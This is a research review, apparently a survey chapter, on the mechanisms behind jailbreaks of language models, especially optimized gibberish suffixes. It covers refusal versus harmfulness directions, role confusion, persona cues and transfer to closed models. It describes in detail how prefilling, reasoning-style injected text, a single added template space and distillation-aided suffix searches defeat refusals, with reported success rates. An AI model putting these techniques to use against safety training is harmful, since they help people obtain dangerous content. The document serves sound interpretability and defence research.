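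The experiments narrow down the malfunction hypothesis. If a suffix caused widespread, random disruption, we wouldn't expect it to shift the model's state in a direction so similar to the shift from AIM or prefix injection, or expect the model to still write a coherent answer. If a suffix does cause a malfunction, it must affect refusal while leaving most of the model's other behavior intact.

To look for differences between attacks, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tried to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. They applied 35 kinds of attack, one of them a GCG suffix, to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five open models. They then trained probes to predict success from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. With familiar kinds of attack, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate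 on the other two. When the researchers left one kind of attack out of training and tested the probes on it, the average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. (The exception was Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training.)

Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features of the model, although they grant that a universal feature might exist that their probes couldn't find. The probes may also have failed on unseen attacks because some attacks succeed much more often than others. On Ministral, for example, AIM worked more than 90% of the time, while the median attack worked 26% of the time. A probe can therefore do well by identifying which attack a prompt uses, but that won't help with an attack missing from its training data, even if all the attacks lower the same refusal signal. So the result doesn't contradict the findings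 of Yu and Ball. It is also weak evidence about gibberish in particular, because the held-out tests used only the ten most successful attacks, and the most successful attack on every model was a worded one. The failure does suggest that worded jailbreaks differ a good deal among themselves.

### Harmfulness without refusal

The refusal direction comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but a model normally refuses the harmful ones and answers the others, so the direction could represent the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse, or a mixture. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't. The two versions should give similar results for plain requests. In a successful jailbreak, however, the model answers a harmful request, so it matters a great deal whether the direction represents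 harmfulness or refusal.

Jiachen Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing the model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template. They used plain requests that the model handled wrongly, both harmful ones it answered and harmless ones it refused. The harmful requests that the model answered had states close to those of other harmful requests at the last instruction token, but close to those of other answered requests at the last template token. The representation of harmfulness thus seems to come first, and the decision to refuse forms in the template tokens. Removing the template tokens from the prompt made models refuse much less.

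Jiachen Zhao and colleagues computed one direction at each place. The two were almost unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but adding either to a harmless request made the model refuse. To tell their roles apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

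A reader of the researchers' forum post objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, so the experiment may cast doubt on whether the refusal direction controls refusal at all. The researchers replied that the name mainly describes what the direction does, and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model produce words of refusal. The two directions would still be separate, but the reply suggests that "refusal signal" can mean no more than a tendency to write "No" or "Sorry".

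The distinction complicates Ball and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks work largely by lowering the model's perception of harmfulness. Their best evidence is the last column of the table. When they removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors, the vectors became much worse at stopping jailbreaks on every model but MPT. But they computed that component from harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and checked it by confirming that it made models refuse harmless questions. Either of Jiachen Zhao's two directions would pass this check, so the component may contain some of the decision to refuse, as Ball and colleagues recognized. When they repeated part of the analysis with a direction averaged over all the prompt's tokens, the drop in harmfulness was smaller on most models.

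In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the refusal and harmfulness signals for three readable or encoded attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and found similar patterns on Qwen-2.5-7B. DAN lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. PAIR's rewritten requests had a low harmfulness signal, even though the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both. These differences make sense because DAN's story gives the model a character who breaks rules but doesn't make the request sound innocent, whereas PAIR rewrites the request itself.

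PAIR is hard to reconcile with the idea that every jailbreak works by suppressing refusal. Yu and colleagues found that it moves a model's state away from the refusal direction, but Chua and colleagues found the refusal signal active in successful PAIR prompts. The results may differ because the studies measured different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12 and separate only in the late layers, and Chua and colleagues took their main measurements at layer 27. In a study that uses a single direction, especially in the middle layers, a fall in harmfulness would look like a fall in refusal. Ball and colleagues also did most of their steering in the middle layers. So these studies may have found a shared mechanism partly because they measured the model where lowering harmfulness and suppressing refusal are hard to distinguish.

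Once a model begins answering, its harmfulness signal can return. Chua and colleagues computed a second pair of directions from the text of replies, and measured each kind of attack at the reply token where its signals peaked. For DAN and PAIR, both signals were high and the model's states resembled those for ordinary harmful text, but the model kept answering. For CodeAttack, both signals returned more weakly. The researchers then trained the models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together in both the prompt and the reply, and the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell by more than three quarters. They did not analyze gibberish suffixes because they considered those covered by Arditi and colleagues' analysis.

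Prefilling gives the clearest example of a model that detects harm and complies anyway. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), writing the start of Qwen2.5-1.5B's reply for it cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 100% to 3%. Later tokens can't affect the model's states at earlier ones, so the attack left its states throughout the prompt unchanged. A harmfulness probe gave an average score of 0.975 to the harmful prompts that the model complied with and 0.055 to harmless prompts. Prefilling also can't have lowered the refusal signal in the template tokens, which also come before the reply, so a model can comply even when that signal is at full strength.

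### Is a suffixed request still represented as harmful?

Like a prefill, a suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the model's state at any token of the request. If the harmfulness signal is high at the last word of a bare request, it is just as high there when twenty tokens of gibberish follow. The suffix can change how the model uses that information at later tokens, namely those of the suffix itself, the template and the reply.

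A worded jailbreak that comes before the request doesn't have this limitation. DAN and AIM usually put their story first, so the story can affect how the model represents every word of the request. Optimized prefixes can do the same. So even if a prompt with a suffix and a worded jailbreak end with the same low refusal signal, the change may begin at different points in the two prompts.

It is less clear whether the later tokens still represent the prompt as harmful. Ball and colleagues found lower harmfulness at the end of the instruction for successful jailbreaks in general, including GCG, though their measure may partly reflect refusal. The size of the drop also didn't match how well a jailbreak worked. Requests for poems caused one of the largest drops but were among the weaker attacks, while "evil confidant", a role-play prompt, caused a fairly small drop on Qwen and succeeded 96% of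 the time.

Using a cleaner measure, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some. In their conference slides, they say more broadly that models identify jailbroken prompts as harmful but don't refuse them. They also built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. It performed comparably to Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe text. It did best on persuasion, where it caught 75% of the prompts on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard.

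A suffix can probably work either by suppressing the harmfulness signal at the template tokens or by leaving that signal intact and blocking the refusal that would normally follow. The suffixes that Winninger and colleagues optimized against harmfulness probes worked as jailbreaks, so lowering some measure of harmfulness can be enough. GCG doesn't select for either mechanism, because it accepts any change that makes the affirmative opening more likely.

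Either outcome could fit both the hidden-cue and malfunction hypotheses. A suffix might lower the harmfulness signal because it contains words that suggest an innocent setting, such as "ecological" in one of Winninger and colleagues' suffixes, or because it draws attention away from the request without suggesting any such setting. It might lower only the refusal signal by conveying an instruction to comply, or by interfering with the attention heads that normally write that signal.

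To tell these routes apart, researchers would have to trace the change in the refusal signal back to the tokens that cause it, for suffixes and worded jailbreaks on the same requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues' method of cutting attention could do part of this. If DAN still worked after the path from its story to the template tokens was cut, but a suffix failed after the same kind of cut, the two would depend on different routes. Another method, LOCA, looks for small changes at particular tokens that restore refusal for a single successful jailbreak. Promptfoo, a company that sells AI security testing, reports in its summary *Jailbreaks Causally Suppress Refusal Representations* that in tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, some jailbreaks depended on suppressing concepts of harm or refusal, while others may work by strengthening concepts associated with a harmless continuation.

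## Do the suffixes carry role or persona cues?

A suffix might stop a model from refusing by changing who seems to be speaking, and the persona account needs some version of this idea to explain the suffixes. The suffix may imitate the markers that separate speakers, so that the model treats part of the user's message as its own words or the developer's, or it may bring out a character other than the Assistant. Either can happen without the other. Prefilling puts words into the Assistant's turn without describing a new character, and the DAN prompt describes one in a message that is plainly from the user.

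Optimized suffixes sometimes contain text that resembles turn markers. The evidence that they make the model adopt another persona is much weaker, partly because nobody seems to have run an experiment that would test this.

### Lookalike turn markers

Geiping and colleagues looked for common themes in the strings from many GCG attacks, most of them on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some attacks were jailbreaks, while others made the model swear, promise a customer a refund, or reveal its system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer places before the conversation). Common tokens included brackets, other punctuation, and "INST", an abbreviation of "instruction" that is part of the turn markers in Llama 2's chat format. Glitch tokens were also common. These are strings left over from web pages, and they have their own entries in the model's vocabulary but rarely occur in training text. Their presence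 suggests that the attacks make the model malfunction more than they convey meaning to it.

Geiping and colleagues identify "role hacking" as one strategy. A string may contain something close to a turn marker, or open brackets or quotation marks without closing them. The model then continues the user's text as if it were unfinished, closes the brackets, and often goes back to behaving normally. In one case, a string of non-Latin characters made Llama 2 swear, close the brackets, write a tag that ends the system prompt, and then apologize that it could not comply. Another chatbot, Amber-Safe, swore and then wrote, "Why are you saying that?", as if the user had sworn.

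These replies are better evidence of role confusion than the fragments alone, but they come from attacks designed to produce one short insult. A jailbreak has to get a whole answer, and the typical GCG reply, which offers a tutorial and then gives it, looks like something the Assistant would write in its own turn.

Geiping and colleagues searched for strings that would make Llama 2 refuse regardless of the preceding text. Of the seven they print, the two longest also contain the turn-marker fragment. The fragment may therefore help a string control the reply in general, perhaps by making the user's message look finished, without making the model more willing to comply.

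They also searched for strings that would affect the output in the same way as a chosen word or marker without containing it. This worked for the name "Sam Altman". Given a garbled string in its place, Llama-2-13B-Chat told a joke about him. But they report, without figures, that attacks based on this kind of imitation were no more successful than attacks optimized directly for the desired reply. They mention the markers for the system's and assistant's turns as possible things to imitate. If posing as another speaker were the main way to control a model, one would expect imitating those markers to work better than optimizing directly for the reply.

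### Banning the fragments from the search

To find out which tokens the attacks needed, Geiping and colleagues restricted which ones the search could use. The table shows the results for strings that make Llama 2 repeat its system prompt. The success rate measures how much of the system prompt the model repeated.

| Tokens allowed | Number of tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 82% |
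| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 80% |
| ASCII | 25,420 | 73% |
| Chinese characters | 700 | 63% |
| ASCII without code | 24,021 | 60% |
| English words | not given | 25% |
| Single characters | 94 | 15% |

Banning code (here brackets, dots and programming keywords) lowered the success rate from 73% to 60%. This ban may have left the marker fragment available, since the fragment appears even in a string from the refund attack that was supposed to contain only words. The non-alphabetic strings are more informative because they can't spell the fragment at all, yet they did slightly better than the default. They can still leave brackets open, but strings of Chinese characters can neither spell the fragment nor leave brackets open, and they reached 63%.

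So neither kind of role cue is necessary for this task. But the Chinese string includes the words for "this passage", "original text" and "previous message", so the search seems to have found part of a written request when it couldn't use markers or code. That fits the hidden-cue hypothesis, although the words have nothing to do with who is speaking.

None of these rates is for jailbreaks, and the results vary a lot between tasks. When the goal was to make a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund, a string of English words succeeded every time and a non-alphabetic one less than 10% of the time. Geiping and colleagues print a jailbreak made entirely of non-alphabetic characters but give no success rate for it. They conclude that the strategies describe current attacks, but "see no evidence that they are necessary". A better test for jailbreaks would ban only the marker fragment and unclosed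 brackets from the search, and compare the result with that of banning equally common tokens unrelated to roles.

### One space after the template

One known weakness of chat templates superficially resembles role confusion. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that adding a single space after the template, where the reply should begin, could stop many older open models from refusing. On 100 AdvBench requests, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B. Llama 2's rate didn't change, and Llama 3's barely did.

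Lin and colleagues explain the effect of the added space by what usually follows a space token in ordinary text. Tokenizers usually join a space to the word after it, so a space rarely forms its own token. When it did in a sample of web text, the next token was usually a number. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to start a numbered list. With the space added, the first token of the reply was a number in 82% of cases for Vicuna and 97% for Mistral. Without the space, it was never a number. Another possibility is that the space alters the marker so that the model no longer recognizes the Assistant's turn.

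This explanation doesn't cover every model, since the original Llama-7B stopped refusing 92% of the time without starting any lists. Where it applies, the refusal fails because of a formatting habit, with no change of speaker or character. The explanation also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a suffix for numbered points worked as a jailbreak on Llama 2 while one for poems didn't. An ordinary suffix can't put a space after the template, because the user doesn't control that position, but it might produce a similar effect from earlier in the prompt.

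### Inferring the speaker from style

A suffix could change who appears to be speaking without containing anything like a turn marker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) showed in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely heavily on style to tell who is speaking. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, assistant, the model's private reasoning, and tool output. They trained linear probes to identify the role from the model's activations. Since the text was the same for every role, the probes could learn only the markers' effect on the activations.

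The researchers next applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The probe for reasoning gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside the user's markers. The effect was similar for other roles. On four models, the probes still gave text written by users a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's when the markers labeled it as tool output.

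Mistaking the speaker can also lead to harmful compliance. Ye and colleagues put text that sounded like a model's own reasoning into the user's message, where it argued for answering a harmful request. Averaged over six OpenAI models, this succeeded about 60% of the time. When they reworded the text to keep the argument but lose the style, the rate fell to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones. The success rate also rose with the probe's reading of the inserted text, from 9% for the lowest readings to 90% for the highest. (Those readings pool the original and reworded versions, so this partly repeats the comparison between them.)

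Ye and colleagues tested only readable text, not GCG suffixes. If models infer the speaker from many cues, a suffix could contain one that people miss. But when style conflicted with genuine markers, models went by the style, so a damaged copy of a marker probably has little effect when the request is obviously from a user. A marker might have more effect in gibberish, which has no clear style of its own.

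The same probes could help settle this by measuring how strongly the tokens of a successful suffix register as the assistant's, compared with random tokens and failed suffixes from the same search. If only the successful suffixes scored high, that would suggest they work somewhat like a prefill, by making the reply seem to have already begun. But the probes were trained on ordinary web text, so researchers would first have to check that they give sensible readings on gibberish.

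### Role-play and the Assistant Axis

The most useful tool for testing the second claim, that a suffix brings out another character, is what Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis, the direction from acted roles to the ordinary Assistant. When they steered pretrained models toward the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as helpful human types, such as therapists and consultants. The axis therefore seems to come partly from characters learned in pretraining, as the persona account predicts.

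In one conversation, a user told Qwen 3 32B to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading. The model's activations started far from the Assistant end, and it gave unethical advice. Requests for explanations and practical instructions gradually moved the activations back toward that end. Once they were back in the normal range, the model refused the next harmful question about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

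Lu and colleagues also tested this pattern across 275 roles. They had a model play one of the roles while answering an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked it a harmful question in the second. The first reply's distance from the Assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers in the second turn (0.39 to 0.52). Harmful answers were very rare when the first reply was near the Assistant end.

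Their method for restricting this movement, activation capping, changes a state h only if it falls below a threshold τ on the axis v:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and the threshold τ is 10. A state that measures 4 on the axis is 6 below the threshold, so the formula adds 6v to bring it up to 10. A state that measures 12 stays as it is. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at about the Assistant's typical value and applied the formula in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This intervention cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks, the only kind tested, by nearly 60%.

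Some evidence suggests that persona and refusal are separate even in role-play. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) computed the direction that a role-play prompt adds to a model's activations. In one test, the jailbreak succeeded 79.5% of the time with this direction suppressed, 38.0% with the refusal direction strengthened, and 17.5% with both changes. The cosine similarity between the two directions also varied with the kind of network, and was positive in two transformers but mostly negative in three other models. We therefore can't infer which way a GCG suffix moves the persona from the fact that it lowers the refusal signal.

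*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) compares the effects of three components of a role-play prompt: the persona, the fictional scenario, and the instructions at the end. A suffix could resemble a role-play prompt in only one of these respects.

### An "evil" direction

Distance from the Assistant doesn't distinguish a malicious character from a merely unusual one. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious character specifically. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on a malicious assistant's answers to everyday questions, such as questions about health. Harmful requests framed to suit that character then succeeded 76% of the time on the fine-tuned Llama and 81% on the fine-tuned Qwen, but at most 1% of the time on the original models.

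Su and colleagues also computed a direction for the trait "evil" and measured the fine-tuned Qwen's average activations along it during replies. The values were high for successful jailbreaks that suited the character and near the baseline for direct malicious requests that failed. The researchers take this as evidence that the jailbreaks activate the character the model had learned, but describe it as correlational.

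The prompts with high values both suited the character and succeeded, so the comparison does not show which of the two accounts for the high values. A successful jailbreak produces a harmful reply, which may register as evil whatever led to it. Separating the two explanations would require prompts that suited the character but failed, or direct requests that succeeded. The researchers had also trained the character into the model, and the original models hardly responded to the same prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks of ordinary chatbots, and even weaker evidence about suffixes.

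### Concept directions under GCG suffixes

Scherbakov and colleagues come closest to measuring how suffixes affect personas. They compared the model's state at the last chat template token with and without a GCG suffix, along 1,036 concept directions, eight of which concern jailbreak personas. On Gemma-2-9B, the largest shift for AdvBench requests was from refusing to reveal secrets in a role-play toward revealing them.

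That looks like a persona cue, but the other large shifts on Gemma make it less convincing. They include shifts toward helping with bioweapons, giving in to gradual escalation, and decoding a message and then complying. A suffix on a single request involves no gradual escalation, so it is more likely that many of these directions share a component that represents going along with something harmful. The directions overlap a great deal. By one measure, the 1,036 in Qwen3-8B amount to only about ten independent ones, and Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large shift may reflect a related concept.

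A further problem with the Gemma result, the clearest sign of role-play, is that the suffixes worked least well on that model and mostly failed. The average harm score of its replies was only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and pushing against the five most shifted directions changed it to 0.09. On Qwen3-8B, where the suffixes worked much better, the same kind of push lowered the score from 0.53 to 0.08, compared with 0.38 for random directions. One of the three largest shifts on that model was toward answering requests in cipher. On Llama-3.1-8B, none of the ten largest shifts concerned role-play, and the top one was toward gaming a model that scores replies.

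### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured the Assistant Axis or an "evil" direction under optimized suffixes. Researchers could test this fairly easily on one of the open models that Lu and colleagues used, by giving it the same harmful requests alone, with a successful suffix, with a failed suffix from the same search, with random tokens, in a role-play prompt, and with a prefilled opening.

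It would also need harmless requests for instructions. Lu and colleagues found that explanations and how-to questions move a model toward the Assistant end, and many AdvBench requests ask for instructions. A harmful tutorial might therefore look Assistant-like simply because it is a tutorial. For the same reason, the most important measurement is at the chat template tokens, before the reply has any content. (Lu and colleagues computed the axis from replies, so one would first check that role-play prompts already register on it at that point.)

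If successful suffixes moved the template tokens about as far from the Assistant as role-play does, and failed ones didn't, that would be the first good evidence that suffixes work by changing the character. Capping could then test whether the movement matters. If steering toward the Assistant led to flat refusals, rather than the harmless answers it mostly produced for role-play prompts, the intervention would probably be restoring refusal directly.

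The movement might instead appear only after the reply had begun, and also appear after a prefilled opening. The change of character would then result from complying rather than cause it. If there were no movement at all, the model would be giving harmful answers while remaining the Assistant by this measure. That would count heavily against a second character taking over, though a defender of the persona account could say that the suffix had changed how the model represents the Assistant. Lu and colleagues also note that a single direction probably doesn't capture everything about the Assistant.

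Suffixes would also help test what the "evil" direction measures, since they supply successful jailbreaks that contain no character a reader can see. If replies to these suffixes measured as high as Su and colleagues' successful jailbreaks, the direction might be responding to harmful content in general. If equally harmful replies measured low, that would strengthen the case that the direction tracks character and weaken the case that suffixes evoke a character.

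A simpler test, which would not need activations, is to add successful suffixes to harmless questions that different characters answer differently, such as "Who are you?" or, from Lu and colleagues' list, a question about people who take credit for others' work. A role-play prompt changes the answers to such questions. If a suffix changed at most the format of the answers, but still made the model comply with harmful requests, it would be hard to argue that the suffix had brought out a different character.

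## Why do some suffixes work on models they were not optimized against?

Suffixes might transfer because they carry meaning, or because models trained on similar text in similar ways share weaknesses unrelated to meaning. Transfer can look like strong evidence for meaning because a closed model such as GPT-4 has different weights from the small open models used in a search, and may split the same string into different tokens. We would not expect a suffix that exploits a quirk of one network's weights to work on another, but several models could respond to the same instruction or style. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how often suffixes transfer, and between which models.

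### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tested three of their suffixes on five closed models, using 388 new requests. They had optimized two of the suffixes on Vicuna alone and the third on Vicuna and Guanaco together. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
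| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of these suffixes succeeds | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The GPT models were the March 2023 versions, and "Claude 1" was Claude Instant 1. The PaLM 2 figures are on the high side because the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The headline rates in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. The text gives success rates of up to 84% on the two GPT models in one place, and 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4 in another.

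The plain "Sure, here's" instruction did much worse than the best single suffix on both GPT models and never worked on Claude 1.

However, the suffixes can't be ranked by a single measure of strength. Adding Guanaco to the search made the suffix far more effective on Claude 1 but somewhat less effective on GPT-4. Joining the three suffixes made the attack much more effective on GPT-3.5 but less effective on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the long input and asked the user to clarify instead of complying.

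Longer searches didn't always improve transfer. In the search on Vicuna and Guanaco, success on closed models rose during the first half, while the loss was dropping quickly, then declined even though the loss was still falling slowly. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. The early changes to the suffix seem to exploit something that many models share, and the later ones something specific to the models in the search.

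### Later attempts to reproduce transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated three kinds of search from the original paper and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They ran each search three times and kept the lowest-loss suffix from each run. Using Llama Guard as the judge, they measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful replies compared with the same requests without a suffix.

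Transfer was inconsistent. The suffixes from Vicuna worked somewhat on Guanaco-7B, and two of the three kinds of search produced suffixes that worked on MPT-7B-Chat. But the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had used DPO or reinforcement learning to train these three models for safety on comparisons between better and worse replies. The team also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

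Optimizing on the resistant models didn't produce suffixes that transferred consistently, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because many of the searches failed to find suffixes that worked even on the model they were optimized on. The suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's own rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for these models, not that none exist.

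In a later study, suffixes succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna-13B, while the original paper had reported more than 95%. When a reader asked about the difference in a forum exchange, the researchers replied that they had reused existing suffixes and relied too much on the claim that these transfer. Once they optimized suffixes for the model and for each request, GCG did about as well as other effective jailbreaks.

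*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a suffix optimized on one model and one request can also work on other requests and other models. The best of 50 suffixes optimized on Llama-2 worked on 92% of the harmful requests. The same set included suffixes that worked on 86% of requests with Mistral, 56% with Vicuna and 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These findings are compatible. Meade and colleagues averaged over a few runs, which is the right way to measure what a typical search produces. Picking the best of 50 suffixes after seeing the results shows what an attacker with some patience could achieve. If suffixes vary a lot, the average can be near zero even though the best one works on most requests.

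Suffixes vary a lot in how well they transfer, even between requests on one model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests for four open models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. In a smaller test on Llama-3.2-1B, with 2,000 ordinary GCG suffixes and 20 requests, only 1.4% of the suffix-request pairs succeeded. So when a suffix transfers to another model, we should ask what is unusual about the suffix as well as what the two models have in common.

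### Closed models in late 2026

Two papers from autumn 2026 tested transfer to closed models. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) optimized suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried them on 200 HarmBench requests. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small network on 1,686 existing GCG suffixes to produce new ones, and tried 100 of the new suffixes on each of 100 AdvBench requests.

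| Test | Closed model | Suffixes tried per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, September 2026, ordinary GCG | GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125 | 1 | 43.3% |
| Same | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 44.8% |
| Rajput and Subramanyam, November 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 99% |
| Same | GPT-4o | 100 | 45% |

With the improved search that Xiao and colleagues propose, the highest rates were 83.5% on GPT-3.5 and 56.7% on the Google model, which is listed in their results table only as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

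The GPT-4o figure counts a request as a success if any of 100 suffixes worked. If the attempts were independent, an average success rate of only 0.6% per suffix could produce that figure, since 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ is about 0.45. The true average may well be higher, because some requests are probably much easier than others. In the same paper, a single suffix worked on 5% of requests with Llama-2-13B-Chat, while at least one of 100 suffixes worked on 96%.

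A model's age and openness don't predict these results well. The ordinary GCG suffixes that worked on almost 45% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite worked on only 5.8% with Gemma-7B, a much older open model also made by Google. All the closed models in these tests are now several generations old, so we can't tell from them how well suffixes transfer to the strongest commercial models today.

### Models that learned from each other

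Zou and colleagues suspected that their attack did well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and earlier work on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer much better between models related in this way. Zou and colleagues proposed distilling Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether the attack on those models improved. They also report that a suffix optimized on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs did better on average than other suffixes across a group of closed models, but this average doesn't show whether it did better on Claude in particular.

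In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) used open models to run an experiment close to the one Zou and colleagues had proposed. They trained a student model on a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safety training, they also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

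They then optimized GCG suffixes on the student and tested them on the teacher. In all three pairs of models, these suffixes transferred better than ones optimized on the student before this training. This held however strong a suffix had to be on the student to be included. The result is good evidence that learning from a model's ordinary answers makes attacks on that model easier to find. The evidence would be stronger with a second control, in which the student learned from an unrelated model, because training on any new data might improve transfer.

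Distillation isn't necessary for transfer, though. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta didn't make by copying ChatGPT, worked on GPT-3.5 for over 40% of requests. Rajput and Subramanyam's suffixes, which came from versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, did better on GPT-4o than suffixes from an older generator that had learned partly from attacks on Vicuna.

A student model can learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests without learning whatever makes its teacher's refusals robust. Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 2 on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without an attack, the student gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of requests on average, nearly as few as its teacher. But suffixes jailbroke it within the first few steps of a search, while the teacher was much harder to attack.

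### Shared representations

Angell and colleagues think distillation helps because it makes two models represent inputs in similar ways. To measure this, they gave 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded its internal state at the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest states. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their lists:

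similarity = (neighbor pairs found in both models) / (neighbor pairs found in either model)

The comparison uses only which prompts are neighbors, so it works even when two models have internal states of different sizes. When Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors, up from about 44.

Before the distillation experiments, the team compared 20 open models from three families. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each model and tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor when the two models were very similar. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so a high similarity score seems to be enough for transfer but isn't required. The prompts came from applying 33 general strategies, such as role-play and encoding,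 to 313 harmful requests, so these results are better evidence about jailbreaks in general than about gibberish suffixes.

Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions and transfer isn't. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than the reverse. The obvious reason is that Llama is harder to jailbreak, so a suffix strong enough for Llama is often strong enough for Qwen. (Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, which would hide a difference of this kind.)

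The measure also can't show whether a suffix transfers because of its meaning. Two models that group the same prompts together probably do so partly because they recognize the same topics and tasks, so both would be able to interpret a hidden instruction. But if their internal states are arranged in similar ways, a meaningless string might also push both in the same harmful direction.

### Patterns that people overlook

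A theory from image recognition describes what two models might share when no person can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, started from the fact that a classifier will use any pattern that helps it predict the right label, whether or not people would notice the pattern. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f assigns a number to each image x. It is useful if it tends to match the label:

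average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still matches after an attacker has made the worst small change δ to each image:

average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small for people to see.

To test whether such features exist, the researchers slightly altered training images until a classifier put them in a wrong class, then relabeled them with that class. An altered picture of a dog might look unchanged to a person but be labeled "cat". A new classifier trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that real images of cats also contain, because quirks of the first classifier would not have helped the second recognize ordinary images. Two classifiers trained on similar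 images will probably both learn such patterns, which would explain why an attack on one often works on the other.

Zou and colleagues mention this theory as a possible explanation of transfer between chatbots. Applied to suffixes, it falls between the hidden-cue and malfunction hypotheses. The model would be responding to a real regularity in text rather than failing at random, but the regularity needn't be an instruction, a style or a role. The single added space that stops some models from refusing is a plausible example, because a lone space tends to come before a number in web text, even though it doesn't mean that a number follows.

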